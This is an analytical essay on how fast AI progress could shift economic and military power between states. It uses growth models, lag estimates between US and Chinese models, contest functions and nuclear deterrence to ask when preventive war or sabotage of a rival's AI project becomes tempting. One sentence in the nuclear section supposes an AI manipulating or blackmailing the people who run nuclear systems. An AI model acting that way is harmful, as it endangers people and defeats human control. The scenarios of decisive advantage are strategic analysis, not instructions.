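In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result is better read as a sign that small amounts of automation outside software might matter a great deal. Bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, so the pace of automation is again as important as σ.

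### Factories that build factories

GATE's missing robots are at the centre of *The industrial explosion*, Forethought's account of how AI would change physical production. It has three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With current physical technology, robot factories could then produce a copy of themselves about once a year.
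3. Nanotechnology builds things with very small machines, which might reproduce much faster.

The key parameter is how long the whole system takes to copy itself. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates this from input-output tables, the government accounts of what every industry buys from every other. If labour were free, the remaining limit would be how quickly industries could make the steel, machinery and electricity they need to expand. The result is again a doubling of physical output roughly every year. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses a case for weekly doubling, though that depends on technology far beyond today's.

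This industrial growth would start later than the acceleration in AI and proceed more slowly. Forethought estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency only every one to four years, and building more robots takes longer than improving software.

Robot production is now growing more slowly still. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, it doubles about every three years, and new factories take time to build. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that control a robot's joints, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. This limit is some 30 times current production, and Epoch AI expects it to rise. Because people still run the industry, these figures are better evidence of when annual doubling could start than of whether it could happen.

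| Model | Key parameter | Doubling time of output | Delay behind AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, default | σ of 0.61 | under 4 years at 30% automation | none in the model |
| *GATE*, with three obstacles | σ of 0.61, and workers cannot switch tasks | 6 years at 40% automation | still no delay in adoption |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | σ of 0.3, slower-improving machines | 28 years in 2075 | many decades |
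| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | σ of 0.3, faster-improving machines | 8 years in 2040 | one or more decades |
| Davidson and colleagues | combined strength of the feedback loops | shrinks towards zero | up to 6 years |
| *The industrial explosion* | time robot factories take to copy themselves | about 1 year | a few years |

The doubling times are converted from the growth rates in each source. The delays are rougher because most of the models do not estimate them separately.

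### How growth changes the threshold

So far, the yearly benefits that the two states divide have stayed the same size. The condition for a breakdown over a long shift,

S > (p + c/(1 − c))/φ − p,

also holds when they grow, but φ, the share of the stakes still to come after the shift, is then larger.

Growth has to end at some point in this calculation, because with a discount factor of 0.96, benefits that grew by more than about 4 percent a year forever would have infinite value. If benefits instead grow by 20 percent a year for ten years, while power is shifting, and then stay constant, they end up 6.2 times as large as today. The years after the shift then account for 83 percent of the total value, compared with 66 percent without growth.

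The table shows the effect in the one-in-three example and the baseline example. All the figures are illustrative.

| Yearly growth for ten years | Share of the stakes still to come (φ) | Total shift needed, one-in-three example | Total shift needed, baseline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 54 points | no shift is large enough |
| 3% | 70% | 50 points | 46 points |
| 10% | 77% | 43 points | 38 points |
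| 20% | 83% | 37 points | 32 points |
| 30% | 87% | 33 points | 29 points |
| 100% | 96% | 28 points | 23 points |

As φ approaches 100 percent, the threshold in the one-in-three example approaches 25 points. With growth of 20 percent a year, even a steady shift over ten years can break the baseline deal, so slow diffusion of AI is less reassuring than it seemed.

Growth lowers the threshold much less when power shifts quickly. For a three-year shift in the one-in-three example, growth of 30 percent a year during the shift lowers the threshold only from 33 points to 30. Growth lowers it more if the boom comes after the shift. If power shifted over three years while the economy stood still, and ten years of 30 percent growth followed, almost 99 percent of the value would come after the shift, and the threshold would be about 26 points. A long delay between AI capability and economic growth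 could produce this pattern, provided that military power could shift before the economy grew.

### Why today's transfers buy less

Rapid growth also makes it harder for the rising state to compensate its rival year by year, because the current year's benefits become a smaller share of the stakes. In the one-in-three example, if the rising state makes all the offers and there is no growth, a year's benefits are 4 percent of the stakes and can offset a shift of about 2.4 points. If benefits are about to grow by 20 percent a year for ten years, this year's benefits are only 0.8 percent of the stakes and can offset a shift of about half a point.

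That is less than the typical one-year shift in the odds between evenly matched rivals, which has been 1.3 points. A historically ordinary change in power could therefore break the deal if the declining state expected to get none of the later surplus.

The rising state could hand over assets that grow with the economy. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, the interest rate equals the return on machines, so a transfer can keep growing after the recipient invests it. A dollar invested at 20 percent is worth $6.20 after ten years, so it grows as much as the benefits in the example. Shares in AI companies, chips or robot factories might therefore keep pace with the stakes, unlike grain or consumer goods.

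If the declining state holds shares in factories on the rising state's territory, the rising state could seize or cancel those shares once it is stronger. Factories inside the declining state are harder to take back, and they also make the power shift smaller by adding to that state's strength.

### Would richer states want less?

All these calculations assume that a government values benefits in proportion to their size. It might instead value every doubling equally, so that going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion matters as much as going from $10 trillion to $20 trillion. Growth then improves every division of the benefits by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how they compare. For a ten-year shift, φ goes back to 66 percent. Such a government would also be more reluctant to gamble everything on a war.

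A still stronger version of the argument is that both sides might have enough. After ten years of 20 percent annual growth, a fifth of what there is to divide would be larger than the whole is today. A declining state that could count on that fifth would have little reason to risk a war. More importantly, a rising state content with the other four-fifths would have little reason to take the rest, which would weaken the commitment problem itself by making the promise to share easier to keep.

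But governments also want output because it makes them strong. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* discusses why physical production matters for military power and why competition makes it hard for any state to settle for slow growth. A state with more consumer goods than its citizens can use may still worry that its rival can build ten times as many drones. States also value status and influence relative to others. Abundance would therefore help more with disputes over wealth than with disputes over security.

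### What a war would destroy

Growth also affects the cost of war, c. If a conflict would wreck the chip factories and data centres behind the boom, both sides would lose much of the future growth they are fighting over. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but can worsen damage, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain.

A modest increase in c would cancel the effect of growth. In the one-in-three example, growth of 20 percent a year lowers the threshold for a ten-year shift from 54 points to 37. If war would destroy 28 percent of the stakes instead of 20, the threshold would return to 54. When almost all the value lies in the future, the condition becomes S > c/(1 − c). In this example, no shift can meet that condition once war would destroy 40 percent of the stakes.

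These percentages are shares of everything at stake, including all future benefits, so even terrible damage may be a small percentage if the economy can recover. Suppose robot factories double output every year for ten years, and a war destroys half of them but nothing else. The remaining factories would replace the losses in a year. The war would delay all later growth by a year, a loss of only about 4 percent of the stakes, and the threshold for a ten-year shift would fall from 28 points to about 6.

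Permanent losses, such as losing a large part of the population or knowledge that no survivor could reconstruct, would matter far more. So would the loss of factories that only specialists in a few places know how to build. War may therefore do the most harm relative to the stakes early in a takeoff, when much of the economy depends on a few such factories, and less once machines can rebuild what it destroys.

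## From fast growth to a widening gap between rivals

However fast AI improves, it shifts no power between two states that improve at the same rate. Suppose both follow the same path of progress, with the follower L months behind. If capability doubles every T months, the leader has gone through L/T more doublings than the follower, so the capability ratio is

R = 2^(L/T).

The formula does not depend on the date. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of 4.5 months, R is about 2.5 today and would still be about 2.5 in ten years, when both states' AI would be about a hundred million times more capable. A shorter doubling time would make R larger but still constant.

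R grows only if progress accelerates, the lag lengthens, or the two states improve at different rates.

### How acceleration stretches a fixed lag

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The table shows how the ratio changes if both states follow this path with a constant lag between them, and if software quality doubles every 4.5 months before the acceleration begins.

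| Leader's doublings | Months since the start | Ratio with a three-month lag | Ratio with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 14 | 50 |

With a six-month lag, the ratio is only about 5 after a year. It then grows tenfold in a little over five months. The follower is improving faster than ever during that time, but only as fast as the leader was six months earlier.

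Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same reasoning to whole economies. If growth accelerates for long enough, the leading country could end up producing more than 99 percent of world output. Forethought thinks this would happen only if the country tried hard to outgrow the others. The country could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, so its rivals might have no obvious moment to object.

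The Industrial Revolution is a slower example. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, even though the new technology eventually spread. The two countries differed in much more than when they got the technology, so the comparison shows only that a gap can widen for a very long time.

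*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* conjectures that the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) shrinks in proportion as technology advances faster. The formula implies this if the advantage requires a fixed ratio, because halving both L and T leaves R unchanged. The essay suggests that a 30-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution and that 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a fairly gradual AI takeoff. Both figures are guesses, and the formula doesn't determine which ratio would be decisive.

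A lag of a few months matters much less for physical production. If robot factories double output once a year, a state six months behind produces about 70 percent as much as the leader. A leader could therefore be 50 times ahead in software while producing only 1.4 times as many drones.

### What happens when progress slows

If software reached its limit at the leader's ninth doubling, a follower six months behind would catch up completely six months later. The ratio between them would fall from 50 to 14 after three months and to about 3 after five. The leader would be more than ten times ahead for only about six months in all. If progress instead slowed back to one doubling every 4.5 months, the ratio would return to 2.5.

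This assumes that the leader does nothing to hold the follower back, and it leaves out what the leader builds in the meantime. If software levelled off while robot factories still had years of growth ahead, the follower would go through most of the industrial boom with AI as good as the leader's. But the leader might have used its brief advantage to design better factories or secure scarce materials.

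A temporary lead can still break a deal, because a war fought during it could have a permanent outcome. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent and returns to 50 six months later, and each side loses 10 percent of the stakes if they fight. At the peak, the leader can expect 80 percent from fighting. If it waits, it can expect at most about 61 percent, because its rival will soon be able to secure 40 percent. The leader is now the declining state, so it has a reason to attack before its advantage disappears. A follower that foresees this has even more reason to act before the peak.

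### How far behind the followers are

The most useful estimates compare Chinese developers with American ones, and open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while developers offer closed models only through services they control.

Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to measure how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's later scores puts Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, about five months behind.

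The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model from the same month. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI tested hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighting each field equally. It estimated each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, using the kind of statistical model that examiners use to compare students who answer different questions.

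DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some private ones, which developers could not have prepared for. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public mathematics test, they scored 97 and 100 percent.

This also helps explain reports that the gap has almost closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent difference in scores from Stanford University's AI Index. A difference in scores doesn't measure how far one model lags another in time, and it has to be small on any test where both models score close to the maximum. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

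Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in 2023–2025. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and generously counted an open model as having caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The lag is six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. Open models scored an average of 8 points lower, which is about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

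In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking ability separately. The leading open model in June 2026, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Open models in 2025 were six to ten months behind. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at four to eight months, based on outside data.

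The next table converts the main estimates into capability ratios, assuming that leader and follower are on the same accelerating path.

| Estimate | Lag | Software ratio at the start | Ratio after the leader's ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, American and Chinese models | 7 months | 2.9 | about 70 |
| CAISI, American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 3.4 | about 90 |
| Epoch AI, closed and open models | 4 months | 1.9 | about 23 |
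| UK AISI, closed and open models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | 1.9 to 2.9 | about 23 to 70 |

Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so the rows on the gap between countries and the gap between open and closed models measure almost the same thing.

The lag may also have changed since the spring. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest advances in hacking it had ever seen. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's next model, from July. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes did not convert the gap between Kimi K3 and the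 American models into months.

### Why released models can mislead

What matters for power is the best system each state has, including those its companies keep to themselves. If the leader waits d_L months before releasing a model and the follower waits d_F months, then

internal lag = released lag + d_L − d_F.

For example, if American developers used new systems internally for four months before releasing them and Chinese developers did so for one, a measured lag of seven months would mean a true lag of ten. On the accelerating path, a ten-month lag would produce a gap of about 150-fold after the leader's ninth doubling, compared with 70-fold for a seven-month lag.

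Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag for open models is probably too low, partly because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Chan and colleagues add that companies use in-house the systems that automate AI research before releasing them, so much of an acceleration could be hidden from outsiders. But followers can hold back their best models too, and if Chinese developers did so for longer than American ones, the true lag would be shorter than the measured one.

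A leader also has more reason to keep its best model private when that model speeds up its research. The measured lag between public models could then stay the same or shrink while the gap between private ones widened. A rival government that relied on public tests might underestimate the coming shift in power and fail to react, or it might assume the worst because it could not check.

### Unequal numbers of chips

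A follower with fewer chips would move along the path more slowly, so assuming a fixed lag is a simplification. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the US share of the world's computing power for advanced AI at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11 percent, measured by the electricity its chips can draw, and assumes it will rise to about 15 percent by 2031.

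In the feedback equation, research effort is proportional to the number of AI copies, and so to the number of chips. At the same level of software, five times as many chips make research 5^λ times as fast, which is five times as fast if λ is 1 and more than twice as fast if λ is 0.5. Suppose two states start level, neither learns from the other, and one has five times as many chips and follows the accelerating path. After its ninth doubling, that state is about 300 times ahead in software if λ is 1, and about 130 times ahead if λ is 0.5. Both gaps are larger than the one a six-month lag produces.

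National totals exaggerate this advantage, because most chips do not serve AI research. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million working chips at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. That is at most about 8 percent each on average. Epoch AI also finds that five large American cloud companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, but they rent much of it to customers. Google, for example, does not make a large part of its chips available to its own AI laboratory, according to Epoch AI.

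If China pooled all its chips in one project, that project could have more computing power than the average American laboratory has today. But if the United States also pooled its chips, China's project would be far behind.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists export controls among the factors that affect who can build the most advanced systems. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China. Such controls work gradually because they limit how many chips the follower can add without removing the ones it already has. If the leader's chip stock tripled each year while the follower's doubled, a fivefold advantage would become 11-fold after two years and 17-fold after three.

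Controls that preserve a lead also enlarge the power shift that the follower fears. Selling chips to the follower would transfer strength to it, which in Fearon's account can remove its reason to attack. The chips would also speed up the follower's military AI, so the leader would sell them only if it valued a stable deal more than a larger lead.

### Copying and learning from the leader

Chinese developers have stayed only about seven months behind with perhaps a fifth of America's chips. Either extra chips bring less of an advantage than the simple equation implies, or followers make up much of the difference by learning from leaders. Followers can read published research, study open models, hire experienced staff and use distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one).

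Estimates of training computation are consistent with this. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. The Chinese model came out only three months later and scored five points lower. A follower can spend less than the leader because it does not have to pay for the leader's failed experiments.

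But copying may not transfer every ability equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is weak at hacking. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Limited computing power could also explain the result.

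A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of learning. Suppose the leader's software goes through three doublings a year and the follower's own research produces two. If learning from the leader also closes the gap at a rate of 50 percent a year, the gap settles at

(3 − 2) / 0.5 = 2 doublings,

or a fourfold ratio. Now let AI make research ten times as fast on both sides. If learning speeds up tenfold too, the gap stays at two doublings. If learning continues at its old pace, the gap grows towards 20 doublings, or about a million-fold. A short takeoff would end long before it got that far, but the lead would keep growing until then.

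Rivals could even learn from the leader more slowly. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would become much less effective once AI systems did all the research, because no people would hold the important knowledge and a rival could not place human spies among the researchers. The commenter also expects a leader further into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. This is plausible but untested. But automated research might create new weaknesses, since a rival that got into the right computer could copy a whole research staff at once.

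Stealing a model would immediately bring the follower's software level with the leader's, but it would not provide the chips to run as many copies as the leader. The stolen model would also lose its value faster as progress accelerated. At today's pace, if the follower did not improve the model, it would fall to a quarter of the quality of the leader's newest software in about nine months. If the follower stole it just before the leader's eighth doubling, the same decline would take about five weeks.

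A thief that used the stolen system for its own research could do better. With as many chips as the leader and equally good research methods, it could keep pace without stealing again. With a fifth as many chips, it would immediately start falling behind again, and could catch up only if it stole repeatedly or the leader's progress slowed.

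## What an AI lead does to the outcome and the cost of a conflict

On an accelerating path, a six-month lag can leave the leader's AI software about 50 times as good as the follower's. Takeoff models give this ratio, R, but not the rising state's chance of winning a war (p) or the cost of fighting (c), which the bargaining condition depends on. A lead in AI could change both p and c.

### From a capability ratio to a chance of winning

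Economists describe wars, lawsuits and election campaigns with contest functions, which convert the opponents' resources into each one's chance of winning. Applied to AI capability, the most common one is

p = R^m / (1 + R^m).

The leader's odds of winning, p / (1 − p), are then R^m, so every doubling of the ratio multiplies the odds by 2^m. The exponent m measures how decisive capability is. If m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever the ratio. If m is 1, a state with twice its rival's capability has two-to-one odds. If m is very large, even a slightly stronger side almost always wins.

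*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reviews several ways to derive this formula. In one, each side's performance is its military strength multiplied by luck, and the side that performs better wins. If luck follows a certain probability distribution, the result is the formula above, with m lower the more luck matters.

The table gives the leader's chance of winning for the ratios that a six-month lag produces today, after the leader's sixth doubling on the accelerating path, and after its ninth.

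| Decisiveness exponent (m) | Ratio of 2.5 | Ratio of 12 | Ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 68% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 85% | 94% |
| 1 | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 3.4 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If two states start with even odds, a 50-fold lead raises the leader's chance of winning by 10 percentage points when m is 0.1 and by 48 points when m is 1. The baseline deal breaks when that chance shifts by more than 22.5 points within a year. If the lead emerged that quickly, the deal would survive when m is 0.1, but when m is 1 the shift would be more than twice the size needed to break it.

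In the table, AI is the only difference between the two states. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula that adds a constant for other advantages, such as being the defender. If those advantages cancel out the leader's 2.5-fold lead today, the odds are now even, and only the ratio's further growth from 2.5 to 50 shifts power. This 20-fold increase raises the leader's chance of winning to 57 percent if m is 0.1 and to 95 percent if m is 1.

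### Evidence from past battles

Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates contest functions for war. One exception, Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009), estimated the exponent m from two sets of battles. For 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, m was about 0.70, so an army with twice as many soldiers won about 62 percent of the time. For 188 observations from the Second World War, m was about 3.4, so a side with twice the combat power won about 91 percent of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the first data set counts soldiers and the second compares combat power.

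A war usually has many battles, which can make a small advantage more decisive. If a war consisted of seven independent battles and the side that won most of them won the war, an army with a 62 percent chance in each battle would win the war about 75 percent of the time. This corresponds to an m of about 1.6 instead of 0.7. But the weaker side can also avoid open battle, find allies or hold out longer than its opponent is willing to fight.

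A study by Rotte and Schmidt, summarized by Jia and Skaperdas, found that better technology had no statistically significant effect on who won battles since 1600. The study used historians' ratings of the battles, and superior numbers, leadership, morale, surprise, logistics and intelligence all raised the attacker's chance of winning. The historians knew who had won, which may have biased their ratings, and battles between armies with similar weapons can reveal little about a 50-fold lead. AI might also improve intelligence and logistics, and superiority in these raised the attacker's chance by about 26 and 20 percentage points respectively.

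Beckley (2018) argues in *The power of nations* that the usual measures of power, such as GDP and military spending, do not subtract what a country spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. Measures that subtract this spending predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately. By the same reasoning, chips used to serve consumers should not count fully towards a state's military strength.

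### Does the ratio matter, or the difference?

In the contest function above, two states that both become a thousand times stronger keep the same chances of winning. Hwang gives an example that casts doubt on this. It isn't obvious that 2,000 soldiers facing 1,000 have the same chance of winning as two facing one.

An alternative formula uses the difference in strength instead of the ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(M₁ − M₂))),

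where M₁ and M₂ are the two sides' strengths and k measures how much the difference matters. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 1, and k is 0.1. The stronger side wins 52 percent of the time. If both sides become 30 times stronger, the difference grows from 1 to 30, and the stronger side wins 95 percent of the time. Under this formula, a takeoff could break a deal even if the follower never fell further behind in relative terms.

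The economist Christian Ewerhart notes that the difference formula fits accounts of military practice better in one respect. Each additional soldier should help more than the last until an army matches its opponent, and less after that. The ratio formula does not have this property. However, Hwang's data on seventeenth-century battles support the ratio formula. He estimated a more general formula with a parameter that is 0 if only the difference matters and 1 if only the ratio does, and found a value of about 1.1. He could not repeat the test for the Second World War, because those data contain only ratios. Neither data set includes anything like a thousandfold growth in strength on both sides, so the evidence for the ratio formula is weakest for the kind of growth a takeoff would bring.

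### From better AI to stronger armed forces

Hwang's exponents describe soldiers and combat power, while R describes software. Connecting the two requires an estimate of how much better software increases military strength, because an army with software 50 times as good is not 50 times as strong.

Suppose multiplying AI capability by R multiplies military strength by R^a. The exponent for AI, m, is then a times the exponent for military strength. If a is 0.1, a 50-fold lead in software makes a state's forces about 1.5 times as strong, and m would be 0.07 with the seventeenth-century exponent for military strength. If a is 0.3, the same lead makes them 3.2 times as strong, and m would be about 1 with the exponent from the Second World War.

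Those values of a are guesses, but they explain why m could plausibly range from below 0.1 to about 1. The value of a would be low if armies still depended mostly on steel, explosives and trained people. It would be high if AI could quickly design new weapons or find weaknesses in the enemy's computer systems. It might also jump once AI passed some threshold, and then no single exponent would describe the whole takeoff.

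### Why a large lead might be decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation rather than as a weapon in itself. It compares a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The paper distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could use means such as cyberweapons or better drones to subdue its rivals in most disputes, but their nuclear deterrent would remain intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize their nuclear weapons and dictate terms.

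In IAPS's review of the debate, Oscar Delaney describes how a leader could gain a military advantage gradually, without inventing a superweapon. Automated research widens a small initial lead, and the leader uses its better AI to interfere with rivals' projects and to build first an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage. Delaney has estimated a more than 50 percent chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. This estimate is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and it assumes that no other country has anything comparable.

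*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two conditions that must hold for superintelligence to give its first developer such an advantage. Military capability would have to leap ahead very quickly, because rivals could otherwise keep up with projects of their own or stop the leader before it finished. The new capability would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The paper argues that people who call for a race to superintelligence must believe both conditions will hold, and that rivals who believed the same would have good reason to attack. It does not argue that either condition will hold.

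Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage can achieve its aims against any opponent, but possibly at high cost. A state with an overwhelming advantage can do so at almost no cost. In the bargaining model, a decisive advantage means that p is close to 1, and an overwhelming one means that c_R is also close to 0. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises to 98 percent. If war would still cost it 30 percent of the stakes, it can expect to gain 68 percent by fighting, so a peaceful deal could leave its rival with up to 32 percent. If war would cost it nothing, a deal would leave the rival with at most 2 percent. A leader that is almost certain to win may therefore still have reason to compromise if war would be costly.

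### Why nuclear forces are hard to neutralize

A state can deter a nuclear attack as long as it could strike back afterwards. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said a rival could take that ability away by destroying every weapon at once, cutting the links between leaders and their nuclear forces, or intercepting the missiles. They doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable.

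Submarines are the hardest target. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but the ocean distorts it and drowns out the faint noise a modern submarine makes. AI could combine readings from thousands of sensors and pick out patterns that people miss. But the other side could use decoys and jamming, and might use AI to hide its submarines better. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one submarine could still end in catastrophe.

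Missile launchers that move by road are more exposed. Finding them largely means recognizing patterns in huge numbers of images, which AI does well, and Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search. The defender can respond cheaply with measures such as camouflage, decoys and faster vehicles, none of which requires advanced AI.

The networks that connect leaders to nuclear forces may be the weakest point. A deep bunker can protect a commander but not necessarily the computers and cables that carry an order. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon proposes isolating these systems completely from outside networks. He admits that isolation would not help against an AI able to manipulate or blackmail the people who run them, but adds that a country facing such an AI would have worse problems than the vulnerability of its nuclear forces.

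An attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying every launcher, which is difficult even with excellent weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently. Its chance of destroying all of them would be only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent each, the chance would rise to 90 percent, still leaving a one-in-ten risk of retaliation. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real target, so its leaders would have to risk their cities on an untested prediction.

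Fearon argues that some of this uncertainty would remain no matter how much intelligence increased. A general who privately tosses a coin to choose between plans is unpredictable until the order goes out. A war between nuclear powers depends on countless interactions and happens at most once, so even a superintelligence would lack the data to forecast it well. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that no computer could combine all the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike.

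These arguments are stronger against a perfect first strike than against the general idea of a new weapon. Winter-Levy concedes that AI might invent methods nobody can foresee. Fearon replies that if we assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics permit, no policy could protect against it and there is nothing left to discuss. That is a fair objection to planning around imaginary weapons, but it does not show that they are impossible. A declining state also acts on what it believes. The editors of the Perry World House volume draw from Karl Mueller's chapter the point that a rival that wrongly expects a disarming strike may attack as readily as one that expects it correctly.

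### How long it takes to field new weapons

Fearon gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well. Someone still has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about training, organization and tactics. People and departments disagree about these decisions, and greater intelligence does not end their disagreements.

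If both states take equally long to turn AI advances into weapons, the delay postpones the power shift without shrinking it. A follower six months behind in AI would field each new weapon six months after the leader. But armed forces replace their equipment slowly, which makes the shift smaller. If, for example, each state replaced its weapons evenly over ten years, a six-month head start would let the leader modernize only 5 percent of its forces before its rival began.

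Software avoids most of this delay. A state can run better AI for hacking or intelligence analysis on computers it already owns, so power would probably shift in these areas first, and rivals would find the shift harder to see. In the Rodriguez interview, Winter-Levy says other countries would notice if a state filled the ocean with sensors or built a vast missile defence, but would be less likely to notice if it suddenly got much better at analysing data it already collects.

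He thinks the danger depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage grows faster than a state can adapt, its nuclear forces become temporarily vulnerable. A fast takeoff could lengthen these periods of vulnerability, but the leading state's bureaucracy might be too slow to exploit them. The leading state might also choose not to. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used that monopoly to launch a preventive war.

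### When war costs too much to fight

In the baseline example, no shift in power is large enough to break the deal if war would cost each side more than about 23 percent of the stakes. A war in which both sides lost their major cities could easily cost more than that. So even a shift from even odds to certain victory might not make war between nuclear powers worthwhile.

An AI lead could weaken this protection by reducing the leader's losses in a war. Suppose war today would inflict losses on each side equal to 30 percent of the stakes, but the rising state expects to be able to disarm its rival next year and fight without any losses. By Powell's condition, a shift of more than about 33 percentage points would then break the deal. If the rising state's expected losses stayed at 30 percent, no shift would be large enough. Removing the rival's ability to retaliate therefore makes the deal more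 fragile both by raising the leader's chance of winning and by letting it demand more, since it has less to lose.

Starting an all-out war today cannot leave the declining state better off if the war would cost it more than about 46 percent of the stakes, even if the rising state is about to become invincible at no cost. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that provoking full nuclear retaliation would be about as dangerous for the rival as letting the United States finish its superintelligence.

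A state might still prefer a terrible war to subjugation, particularly if its leaders expected to lose their lives or their regime either way. The model can represent this with a lower cost of war for those leaders than for their population.

Winter-Levy, following the strategists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, says that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who is more willing to risk escalation. By his estimate, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. If m were 1 and strength were measured by economic size, the United States would have a 94 percent chance of winning. Yet it cannot simply impose its will on Russia, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over any issue it cares about enough. So a leader in AI might gain a lot in disputes over trade or influence but very little in disputes where its rival's survival was at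 stake.

### Why sabotage needs a smaller shift

A state that finds all-out war too costly can attack the source of the power shift instead. A cyberattack on a rival's AI project, or a limited strike on its infrastructure, might keep the balance of power from changing, though it would not decide who controls the stakes. Katzke and Futerman add that having non-nuclear options could make a preventive attack more likely, because the attacker may expect a milder response.

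A simple calculation shows how much lower the threshold could be. Suppose the odds are even today and the terms of peace always follow the odds, so the declining state gets half of the benefits now and will get less after the shift. Attacking the rising state's AI project has a chance s of preventing the shift and a chance q of starting an all-out war that would cost the declining state half of the stakes. To prevent the attack, the rising state can offer its own half of this year's benefits, worth 2 percent of the stakes. Sabotage then pays if

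sδΔ > 0.5q + 0.02.

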